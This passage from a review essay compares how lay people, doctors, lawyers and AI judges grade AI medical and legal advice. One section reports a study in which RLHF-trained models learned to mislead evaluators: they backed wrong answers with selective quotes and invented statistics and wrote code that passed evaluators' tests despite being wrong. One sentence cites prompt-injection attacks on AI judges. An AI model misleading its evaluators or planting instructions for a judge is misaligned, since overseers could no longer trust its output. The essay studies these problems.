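The primary care doctors had a harder task. They had to type up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph, with no patient history. The AI's expected accuracy was 79%. The doctors' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without help, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Predictions alone helped most (25.8 points, 16.8 to 34.9) and written explanations helped least (17.7 points, 9.0 to 26.4), but that difference could be due to chance.

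When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed. Columbia calls their expertise a "firewall", but the result is weaker evidence of resistance to the AI than that word suggests. The doctors' accuracy started at 11.5%, so it couldn't have fallen by 21 points, whereas the lay participants started at 70%. The score also wouldn't change if a doctor deferred to the AI by replacing one wrong diagnosis with another.

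Because the two tasks were not comparable, Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. They used "deferential" to describe participants who answered correctly only when the AI did. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among doctors than among students (0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 percentage points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease (2.2 to 12.4).

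These differences fit the idea that expertise protects people, but the measure doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. Each participant saw only two or three cases in which the AI was wrong. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get all of those cases wrong about three times in four, and could easily look deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the rest). A more informative measure would be the share of initially correct diagnoses that doctors later abandoned.

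Specialists may make better use of explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with plain AI support and 82.7% when the AI also explained its predictions. The average gain was small, and 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. These figures combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they can't show whether the explanations made the AI's errors more persuasive.

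### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. In both experiments, some participants answered before seeing it. Others saw the advice with the image, answered, and then reconsidered after the researchers had hidden the advice.

When people saw the AI's answer first, the raw deferential share was on average 8.4 percentage points higher among lay people and 19.0 points higher among doctors who received written explanations. Neither difference was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. For those doctors, the adjusted difference was 12.1 points, with a confidence interval from −4.4 to 28.6. Even so, both Columbia and Zewe report that seeing the AI's answer first made people, including doctors, more deferential.

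Final accuracy was also about the same in either order. Lay people who answered first did 0.5 points better (−1.7 to 2.6), and doctors who answered first did 2.0 points worse (−9.1 to 5.0). The AI was usually right, so any extra deference would have helped on most images and hurt on a few. Similar averages therefore don't rule out an effect.

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The experiment gives only modest support for this, but the practice takes little effort. If the clinic's family doctor writes down each diagnosis first, the clinic also gradually builds a record of how often the doctor is right unaided. The private-solver model depends on this unaided accuracy, which is hard to measure once the doctor has seen the AI's answer.

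### Supplying information and choosing from the advice

In the skin experiments, the AI already had the image it needed. A patient who consults a chatbot has to describe the problem before judging the answer, so a bad outcome may have nothing to do with the patient's judgment. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) collected evidence on both steps in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

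Researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name the conditions that might be responsible and to choose what the patient should do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four others listed the relevant conditions. Participants used one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

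The models did well when the researchers gave them the full scenario, but much worse in conversation. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

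The control group did better than all three groups that used a model, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (1.45 to 2.13). The four groups did not differ significantly on what to do next, and about 43% of all answers were correct.

The first drop, of about 26 points on average, came mainly from missing information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out some of the necessary information. Participants added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

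The second drop was larger, at about 34 points or more. A relevant condition had often appeared on the screen by this stage, but participants left it out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. Picking from the suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so participants chose only slightly better than chance. Lay people showed the same weakness when they rated low-accuracy answers almost as highly as accurate ones.

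Some of the second drop may have happened because participants forgot a suggestion or didn't bother to list it. Participants were also describing symptoms they had read about, and people with real symptoms might describe them better or worse. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. That would reduce the first drop, but users would still have to choose between the suggestions.

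People also need to know what to do once they have identified a condition. Lutton (2026) describes a randomised trial in *JAMA Dermatology* in which people using an AI tool identified skin conditions from photographs 22.8% of the time, compared with 7.9% for those using standard methods. However, the tool did not improve their understanding of what to do next.

Bean and colleagues found that tests without real users would have missed these problems. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which the people using them scored below 20%. Simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results were only weakly related to the participants' results. A clinic that wants to know whether patients can use an AI system safely therefore has to watch real patients use it.

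### Training a model against weak judges

Developers often train language models on people's ratings, so the weaknesses of today's judges can shape the models that later judges have to check. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers. A second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If people tend to approve well-argued mistakes, this training rewards the language model for making them.

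Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training, without any attempt to make a model deceptive. They used two small, long-outdated models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

The researchers tried two rewards for the question-answering model. One was modelled on people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest available tests. This stood in for human checking, because evaluators in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests per program.

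New evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 who judged question-answering had three minutes per answer, and the 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes. All earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Verdicts that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
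| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training made the answers barely more accurate. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time afterward, which is worse than chance. In the private-solver model, r, the chance of endorsing a wrong answer, depends on the judge and the questions, but here training the system under review raised it from about 0.41 to 0.65.

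Before training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and it supported them with selective quotations or invented statistics that evaluators found convincing. Training also made the programming model's code harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests. Its wrong programs could then pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas its wrong programs from before training typically failed the first. In one example, an evaluator accepted a program written after training that passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the program written before training passed 58.3% and was easily recognized as wrong.

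Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for answers that were actually correct, its accuracy improved and its mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than RLHF itself.

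Evaluators had three minutes, which is too short to read a passage of several thousand words, and they might have caught more errors with more time. But giving more time only to the people who supply the training ratings may not be enough. The task-specific reward imitated people who had worked without a time limit, and approval of wrong answers still rose by 24 points. The study also did not compare evaluators of different skill, so it can't show whether experts would have been harder to mislead.

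A similar problem could arise at the clinic if the AI's developer trained the system on patients' ratings. Ratings might then rise because the answers had become more persuasive, so the clinic would need to check their accuracy using people or sources that had played no part in the training.

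## How lay people, lawyers and AI judges assess legal work

Researchers can rarely check the quality of legal work against its outcome, though they can sometimes check a pathologist's grade against what later happened to the patient. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench* that a strong brief may lose because of bad facts or a judge's preferences, while a weaker one may win because the law clearly favours its side. Studies of legal work therefore rely almost entirely on lawyers' opinions as their reference standard, and lawyers often disagree.

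### Why legal answers are hard to grade

A legal question can have several good answers. *SoK* explains that German law therefore bars examiners from marking a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently, with weighty reasons. Examiners also may not penalise the same mistake twice. If a candidate wrongly decides at the start that a contract is void, the examiner has to judge the later steps in light of that decision. A grader who only compares the answer with a model solution could break both rules.

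The right answer to a legal question also depends on the jurisdiction and the date. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains realistic questions written by lawyers and finance professionals, covering 114 countries and territories. A lawyer qualified in one of these places may be a weak judge of answers to questions from most of the others, and a new statute can make last year's correct answer wrong.

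False citations are a further problem, because an invented case looks just like a real one. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) cites the US case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer in a suit against an airline relied on cases that an AI had made up. Anyone can check whether a source exists, but it takes legal knowledge to see that a real provision doesn't apply.

One question in the study concerned a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT's answer kept that name and described the section as a ban on obstructing the road. A lawyer assumed the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which prohibits breaching a traffic order for a particular road. A lay reader has no obvious way to choose between the two answers.

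### How far lawyers agree with one another

In a 1968 study that *SoK* describes, 17 professors at US law schools each marked one set of essays, with no scoring guide to follow. Grades from one professor alone had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 would mean that the grades reflected only differences between the essays. The average of all 17 professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96. Averaging removes most of the noise, but usually only one professor grades a student's essay.

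*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites a German experiment in which 23 graders marked beginners' exam answers on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer differed by an average of 6.47 points. The pass mark in German state exams is 4 on this scale, so a gap of that size can easily separate a pass from a fail. In the paper's own study, three reviewers graded each of 45 case solutions without seeing one another's grades, and the average gap between the highest and lowest grades was 5.2 points. Three graders normally span a narrower range than a larger group, so these reviewers may have disagreed more than the 23 graders did.

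They did so despite sharing a rubric, but its criteria were general and applied to every case. A marking scheme written for the particular case seems to help more. *SoK* tabulates another German mock exam, in which grades had a spread of 5.25 points in a group without such a scheme and 2.94 in a group with one.

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 AI judges graded the same 15 essay answers, using the official grading regulation and a model answer. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is read much like kappa but works for more than two graders. The examiners' alpha was 0.75 on the answers to two of the questions and −0.34, worse than chance, on the five answers to the third.

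That question was about when a director who acts without authority binds the company. Three candidates reached the right result without citing the decisive section, which protects people who deal with the company in good faith. The regulation doesn't specify how serious such an omission is. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

Of the 26 AI judges, 22 scored in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the strict examiner's reading. Three leading models had an alpha of 0.77 across all 15 answers, compared with 0.36 for the examiners. The AI judges had mostly settled on one of two readings that the regulation allows, so their higher agreement doesn't by itself show that they were more reliable. The strict reading came from one examiner and mattered for three answers, so the study can't show whether AI judges generally side with the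 majority or were lenient only about this omission.

### Three AI scripts, marked twice

The widest gap between lawyers and an AI judge in these studies comes from Poland. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three AI systems on the 2025 qualifying exam for the National Board of Appeal, which decides disputes over public contracts. For the written part, each system had to draft a judgment on an invented case. The official committee marked the drafts. The researchers then had GPT-4o mark them too, using the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

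Each cell shows the committee's mark first and GPT-4o's second.

| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic of the ruling (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
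| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

A candidate needed 50 points and no "cardinal errors" to pass, so all three systems failed under the committee's marking. They would have passed comfortably under GPT-4o's. For language and style, the committee's and GPT-4o's marks were only a point apart for GPT-4.1 and Claude, but GPT-4o gave Bielik, a smaller Polish model, a much higher mark than the committee did. The two disagreed mainly on legal substance. The committee gave every script 0 out of 30 for legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave every script 28. Legal provisions and factual analysis account for 50 of the 51 points between the two totals for GPT-4.1's script.

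GPT-4o caught one important error in Bielik's answer but gave it far too little weight. In the exam case, a public buyer had rejected a bid because a document was incomplete. According to the answer key, the buyer should have asked the bidder to complete it under Article 107(2) of the procurement law. Bielik relied on Article 107(3) instead. GPT-4o called this "a minor discrepancy" and took off 2 points, while the committee concluded that Bielik had misidentified the central legal issue.

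GPT-4.1's draft looked so professional that it impressed even the committee at first. On closer reading, the members found that it had invented a problem that was not in the case and supported its conclusions with irrelevant rulings.

But the study used only three scripts, and all of them failed. GPT-4o might have given a good script 90 as well, or 100, so we can't tell how well it separates good work from bad. The committee knew that AI systems had written the scripts, which may have made it harsher, though its members denied it. GPT-4o's instructions did not mention that a cardinal error means failure. The judge and the candidates are all old models now.

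*SoK*, which searched for studies of automatic legal grading up to October 2026, lists no repeat of the Polish experiment with newer models. Related studies suggest that AI judges are not always lenient. In Nagl and colleagues' study, a newer judge, GPT-5.4-mini, gave almost the same marks on average as the human reviewers, and its marks correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average mark for each solution. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the AI judge was stricter than the human raters. It rejected 15% of the answers they accepted and accepted 3% of those they rejected.

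But the Polish scripts all came from AI systems, and Nagl and colleagues found their judge weakest on AI-written solutions, where the correlation fell to 0.64. They also tested how close GPT-5.4-mini and five human reviewers came to the marks given by each task's author. GPT-5.4-mini did as well as three of the reviewers on human-written solutions, but as well as none of them on AI-written ones. This comparison used only 15 AI-written solutions, although all six AI judges in the study showed the same drop.

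### Whether lay people would act on the advice

The Polish committee worried that fluent but wrong texts would mislead people without legal training. Schneiders and colleagues had already measured how willing such people are to follow AI advice. They wrote 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law, based on posts from a Reddit forum. ChatGPT and three lawyers, one for each area, answered the questions. In the first two experiments, participants rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

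| | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Experiment 1, source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Experiment 2, source hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When the source was hidden, people were significantly more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on the lawyers', and this result held in the second experiment with new participants. The differences were small, and most people felt fairly confident about both kinds of advice. When the source was shown, the difference was no longer significant, mainly because people rated the lawyers' advice higher.

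In the third experiment, 110 people judged whether a lawyer or an AI had written each text, and they did slightly better than chance (AUC 0.59). The experiments did not test whether people could recognise bad advice, which is a different skill from recognising an AI's style.

The wording of the advice may explain the preference. ChatGPT's texts were shorter, averaging 124 words to the lawyers' 170, so people were not simply rewarding length, as the physicians who compared medical answers may have done. ChatGPT's texts were also harder to read, averaging 72 on the Lix readability index, where 60 counts as very difficult, while the lawyers' texts averaged 57. Participants may have mistaken difficult language for expertise, or they may have liked shorter answers. ChatGPT may also have sounded more certain, since lawyers tend to hedge. The experiments can't separate these explanations because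 the texts differed in all these ways at once.

Nobody checked whether the advice was correct, so we can't say that participants preferred the worse advice. In one question, a homeowner wanted a metal fence, but the council had refused permission and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying with the council. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height rules needs no planning permission, and that its colour and material matter only in special cases such as a conservation area or a listed building. If the lawyer was right, a homeowner who followed ChatGPT's advice might have given up the metal fence unnecessarily.

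People with legal training also find it hard to agree on the dangers of AI advice. In *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), two doctoral researchers in law separately labelled Reddit discussions of such advice. Their agreement on each reply's stance had a kappa of 0.66. Their labels for the types of legal risk in a post had an average overlap of only 0.36, where 1 means identical.

### Turning one judgment into many

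*PRBench* uses rubrics that replace the question "Is this good advice?" with many smaller ones. Its 182 professionals wrote 500 legal and 600 financial tasks, each with 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria. Each criterion has a weight, from +10 for something essential to −10 for something that makes the answer invalid or harmful. The score is the total weight of the criteria that apply, divided by the total positive weight.

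A person who knew nothing about planning law could score answers to the fence question using criteria written by a planning lawyer. Suppose the lawyer writes three. An answer earns 10 points for saying that a fence within the height rules needs no permission and 5 for mentioning conservation areas, but loses 8 for simply telling the homeowner to obey the council. The lawyer's answer would score 15 out of 15. ChatGPT's answer mentioned conservation areas but told the homeowner to obey the council, so it would score 5 − 8 = −3.

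*Beyond Case Law* offers some evidence that people without specialist legal training can grade legal answers when they have reference material. Two of its authors, who had no such training, graded AI answers using the official answer and the relevant legal documents. Their grades agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, but agreement doesn't show that the grades were correct.

Akyürek and colleagues tested whether AI judges could apply their criteria. For 101 tasks, two experts and three AI judges decided which criteria the answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met.

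| Judge | Average kappa with experts | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

The best AI judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The comparison is fair in one important respect, because it measures each AI judge's agreement with individual experts. Many studies instead use the majority view of several experts, which is less noisy and so easier to match. But the figures combine law and finance, so agreement on the legal tasks alone could be lower.

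*PRBench* and the Polish study gave their AI judges different tasks, so their results conflict less than they seem to. In the Polish study, "legal provisions" was a single criterion worth 30 points, and GPT-4o had to decide how many points to deduct for each mistake. In *PRBench*, experts had already decided how much each item was worth, and the AI judge only had to check whether it was present.

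Other studies find that AI judges do better with guidance written for the task. *SoK* describes a comparison on 205 student scripts from four US law-school finals. GPT-5's grades correlated with the professors' at 0.78 to 0.93 when it used their rubrics, and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it had only a basic prompt. A review of the largest differences found mistakes by both the professor and the model. On a set of German exams, adding a sample solution and a marking scheme also brought GPT-5 closer to the human graders, but made GPT-5.1 agree with them less.

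### What the criteria leave out

Adding up points can hide a fatal error. If the positive criteria for a task in *PRBench* total 100 points, an otherwise perfect answer that contains one error with the maximum penalty still scores 90%. That answer would fail the Polish exam. *SoK* suggests defining such errors in advance and lowering the grade or deducting points for them, but examiners disagree about which errors deserve this.

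Defensible alternatives are also hard to fit into a list. *SoK* gives the example of an exam in which question A is worth 4 points and step B is worth 6, but B arises only if the candidate answers yes to A, so a candidate who defensibly answers no never reaches it. Marking that answer out of 10 penalises the candidate for a defensible answer, while marking it out of 4 can give full marks for much less work. The examiner has to decide what would be fair, and none of the automatic graders that *SoK* reviewed had been tested on such cases.

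Expert review of a rubric may not catch criteria its author failed to foresee. Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria in *PRBench* as accurate and relevant, but reviewing criteria one at a time doesn't show whether any are missing.

The way researchers build legal tests can also hide disagreement. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), an automatic system scored pairs of answers against rubrics, and a pair was kept only if a human annotator agreed with the system about which answer was better. This makes the labels cleaner, but it removes many of the pairs on which lawyers might reasonably differ. *PLawBench* (2026), a test based on Chinese legal practice, chose the AI judge whose scores most closely matched those of human legal experts. Akarajaradwong and colleagues warn that choosing judges this way favours those that share the majority's reading on points the rules don't cover.

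Rubrics also require a lot of expert time. Each task in *PLawBench* took about three hours, according to *SoK*. Rubrics don't protect an AI judge from manipulation either. In one study that *SoK* cites, attacks that hid instructions in the answer succeeded 56.9% of the time against AI judges that used rubrics.

### Comparing documents instead of scoring them

Practising lawyers may judge quality better by comparing whole documents than by scoring them with rubrics. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work at three levels of quality for each of 30 tasks from commercial legal practice, such as revising a clause in a client's favour. Experienced attorneys scored some of the documents with expert-written rubrics and compared others in pairs.

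The attorneys' comparisons put the three levels in almost exactly the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.908. Their rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.150 and took more than twice as long. However, the 0.908 figure depends on combining about 51 comparisons per task. One attorney's preference is still weak evidence, because individual comparisons favoured the better document only 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, barely above chance.

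The experiment's design may also have favored comparison, because the researchers created the quality levels by changing the instructions to the model, so a better document tended to be better in every respect. *SoK* objects that real answers differ in which issues they cover, which rubrics are designed to capture, and that nobody had checked these rubrics against graded work. The documents' intended order also does not prove their legal quality, although an attorney with over 30 years of experience had judged the differences realistic.

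AI judges also did better with comparisons, but their rankings still differed from the attorneys'. In *SoK*, GPT-5.4's rankings correlated with the attorneys' at 0.38 when it compared documents and at 0.20 when it used the rubrics. An AI judge can therefore agree with experts about whether an answer contains a particular point, as in *PRBench*, but disagree with them about which document is better.

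## How AI judges compare with experts

The results of medical studies of AI judges are as mixed as those of the legal studies. Some AI judges match physicians and others do barely better than chance, depending heavily on the task and on how the researchers measured agreement.

### How researchers validate an AI judge

To compare an AI judge with experts, researchers have both score the same answers under the same instructions. They measure how often the judge agrees with the experts and how often the experts agree with one another. If the two rates are about equal, researchers tend to call the judge expert-level.

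The comparison can go wrong in a simple way, which Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, were careful to avoid. Five language models filled in the missing term in 3,800 German medical exam questions. Physicians marked each answer as correct or incorrect, and nine AI judges did the same. All ten physicians on the panel marked the same 200 questions, which allowed several comparisons:

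- Two physicians agreed with each other with an average kappa of 0.612.
- A single physician agreed with the majority of the other nine with an average kappa of 0.709.
- Gemini 3 Flash, the best AI judge, agreed with the majority of all ten with a kappa of 0.694.

Gemini matched the physicians' majority view about as well as a typical physician on the panel, whose kappa was 0.709. Its kappa was also higher than the 0.612 between individual physicians, but that comparison is unfair because a majority view is easier to match than one person's verdict. The other eight AI judges had kappas between 0.33 and 0.62.

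The choice of reference standard can matter even more. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes an AI judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. A paper that reported only the first figure would make the judge look much closer to the experts.

The same review collects results from studies that compared AI judges with experts. Simple agreement ranged from 66% to 96% in 13 studies that reported it, with a median of 83%. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten that reported it. AI judges tended to do better on narrow tasks with clear criteria, such as checking the facts in a hospital summary, than on open-ended ones such as rating counselling. Agreement can also fall when the material changes. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts, but 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts.

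Many healthcare studies do little to check their AI judges. Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 49 such studies and found that 13 used no human evaluators and the others used a median of three. Only 13 of the 49 tested their judge for any kind of bias.

### Why matching the experts can prove little

When experts often disagree with one another, an AI judge can match their level of agreement without judging well. Suppose two nephrologists each give the right pass-or-fail verdict on 90% of answers and make their mistakes independently. They agree with each other on 82% of answers, while coin flips would match either of them on 50%, so even a short test can distinguish an expert from a coin flip. Now suppose the answers are so hard that each nephrologist is right only 60% of the time. They then agree on 52%, only two points above chance, and a test would need about 2,500 answers to detect that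 difference clearly.

HealthBench is a collection of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Li, Akhtar and colleagues report that agreement on it, measured by macro F1, ranged from 0.569 to 0.730 between physicians and from 0.572 to 0.706 between the AI judge and physicians. These ranges are almost the same, but random verdicts can reach 0.5, so at the lower end physicians agree with each other only slightly more than guessing would produce, and the AI judge does no more than match that. For the same reason, GPT-4.1's small lead over physicians on this test, which the study of Google's AI Overviews relied on, is modest evidence that it judges well.

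However, even when experts agree little with each other, an AI judge may agree with them still less. For *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* (2026), Burn, Zwick and colleagues asked nine physicians at a Swiss hospital to rate 150 AI-written notes, five for each of 30 hospital stays. The physicians' scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.33. Still, when the researchers checked which of two models' notes each rater preferred, pairs of physicians chose the same one 62% to 74% of the time. The AI judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, agreed with individual physicians only 46% to 58% of the time, and random choice would give 50%. The physicians shared some standard of quality that the AI judge's choices didn't reflect. Qwen 2.5 dates from 2024, so a current model might do better.

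Noise in expert judgments also makes it harder for researchers to tell whether something works. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool called AI Consult, which warned them about possible errors as they wrote up a visit. Independent physicians then checked the records for errors. By their count, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. When GPT-4.1 judged the visits, the reductions were 19% and 22%.

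GPT-4.1 could be the more accurate judge, because random mistakes by human raters make two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose the tool actually cut the share of visits with an error from 40% to 30%, a reduction of 25%. Raters who miss one error in five and wrongly flag one sound visit in five would report a fall from 44% to 38%, a reduction of only 14%.

But AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, an earlier model from the same developer. Clinicians who followed its warnings would have fixed the problems GPT-4o detects, and GPT-4.1 may check for much the same ones. If so, its ratings would overstate how much the tool helped. The published comparison can't separate these explanations, though errors fell in both the physicians' ratings and the AI judge's.

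### The same judges on five tasks

The most detailed comparison so far is by Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*. They gathered 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given in earlier studies to answers by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. They then had AI judges score the same answers, using the original rubrics, on five tasks:

- **Published puzzles:** lists of possible diagnoses for difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, scored from 0 to 5.
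- **Diagnostic reasoning:** written reasoning about a case, scored on a detailed 19-point rubric.
- **Management:** decisions about tests and treatment, with a separate rubric for each question.
- **Consultation notes:** scored out of 10 for summary and reasoning.
- **Emergency patients:** lists of possible diagnoses for real patients at a Boston hospital, scored from 0 to 5.

An AI judge counted as agreeing with the physicians if its score differed from theirs by at most one point on the 0-to-5 scale, or by at most 10% of the maximum score on the other tasks. PrecepTron, in the table, is a small model that the researchers trained on physicians' scores.

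| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | PrecepTron | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published puzzles | 74% | 83% | 87% | 92% | 92% |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 28% | 68% | 30% | 61% | 67% |
| Management | 84% | 80% | 71% | 80% | 95% |
| Consultation notes | 82% | 78% | 75% | 81% | 77% |
| Emergency patients | 91% | 86% | 87% | 91% | 88% |

None of the untrained models matched the physicians on all five tasks. Claude and Gemini each matched them on two, and GPT-5 matched them on none. Claude led on notes and emergency patients but was last on diagnostic reasoning.

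Agreement with physicians on diagnostic reasoning ranged from 28% to 68%, and much of that spread came from how harshly the AI judges marked. Physicians gave these answers 74% of the available points on average, and so did Gemini. GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. A judge that marks everything 15 points too low will almost never land within 10 points of the physicians, even if it ranks the answers in the right order. The researchers also calculated a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. GPT-5 scored 0.54 and Claude 0.48, so they judged these answers poorly, but not as poorly as their agreement rates of 30% and 28% suggest.

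Gemini did slightly better than the physicians by simple agreement (68% against 67%) but worse by weighted kappa (0.80 against 0.92). When physicians disagreed with each other, their scores were usually close, while Gemini's were sometimes far off. Buckley and colleagues compared the AI judges with the physicians' settled or average score where one existed, but compared physicians with one another. As in the German study, this makes the AI judges look a little better than they are. The test answers in diagnostic reasoning came from just four cases, so a few unusual cases could change the ranking.

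Claude was the harshest of the three on the published puzzles, where it gave 71% of the points and the physicians gave 88%, but the most lenient on emergency patients, where it gave 82% and the physicians gave 78%. Users therefore couldn't correct its scores by simply adding points. Nor could the clinic assume that a judge validated on diagnoses would be equally strict about treatment advice. It would have to test the judge again on the new task.

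### What tuning achieves

PrecepTron began as Qwen3-32B, an open model small enough to run on one graphics processor inside a hospital. The researchers trained it on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task, adding a small set of adjustable weights without changing the original ones. On diagnostic reasoning, training on 93 scored answers to two cases raised its agreement with physicians from 46% to 61%, and its weighted kappa from 0.62 to 0.80. Agreement improved on all five tasks.

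The model's agreement on consultation notes fell from 76% to 67% when its instructions included five scored examples. An automatic method for improving the instructions lowered its agreement on management from 72% to 63%.

The mix of training examples mattered too. Physicians had given most answers high marks, so a model could do fairly well by always guessing a high mark. The researchers prevented this by repeating the low-scoring examples during training. Without the repetition, the weighted kappa for consultation notes fell from 0.72 to 0.51, though simple agreement barely changed. Even with the repetition, the kappa for emergency patients fell from 0.68 to 0.60 after training, while simple agreement rose.

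Tuning teaches a model to mark as one group of physicians does, whether or not they are right. Buckley and colleagues used PrecepTron to rescore the answers from five well-known studies and got the same main findings. This shows that the model had learned the original panels' standards, but, as the researchers acknowledge, it is not independent support for the findings, because any bias in those panels would carry over.

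One of Buckley and colleagues' own examples may show this happening. They gave GPT-5 only the opening words of a case about a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart and fatigue. GPT-5 suggested an overactive thyroid with an irregular heartbeat and two other rhythm problems. The woman actually had a hole between her gullet and the sac around her heart, a complication of an earlier heart procedure. PrecepTron gave the list 5 out of 5, the mark for including the correct diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues call this a borderline judgment that might reflect the leniency of the physician whose marks PrecepTron had learned from. That seems too generous, since none of the three suggestions mentions the hole, and the mistake could equally be PrecepTron's own.

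A judge that applies a rubric exactly as physicians do will also reproduce the rubric's faults. After reading no more than about 40 words of each case, GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in its list of ten for 42% of the published puzzles, by PrecepTron's scoring, and put it first for only 12%. Some rubrics evidently reward a well-informed guess.

To help decide who should judge, researchers could train one copy of the model on family doctors' marks and another on specialists' marks, then have both score thousands of answers and see where their scores differ. Buckley and colleagues suggest swapping panels in this way but did not try it. For a clinic with a few hours of a nephrologist's time, they recommend starting with 50 to 100 scored answers, including some bad ones, because a judge trained only on good answers learns little about recognising poor ones. But if the nephrologist wrongly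 approves of an outdated drug, the trained judge will probably approve of it too, and comparing its marks with the same nephrologist's won't reveal the error.

### Whether AI judges resemble lay people

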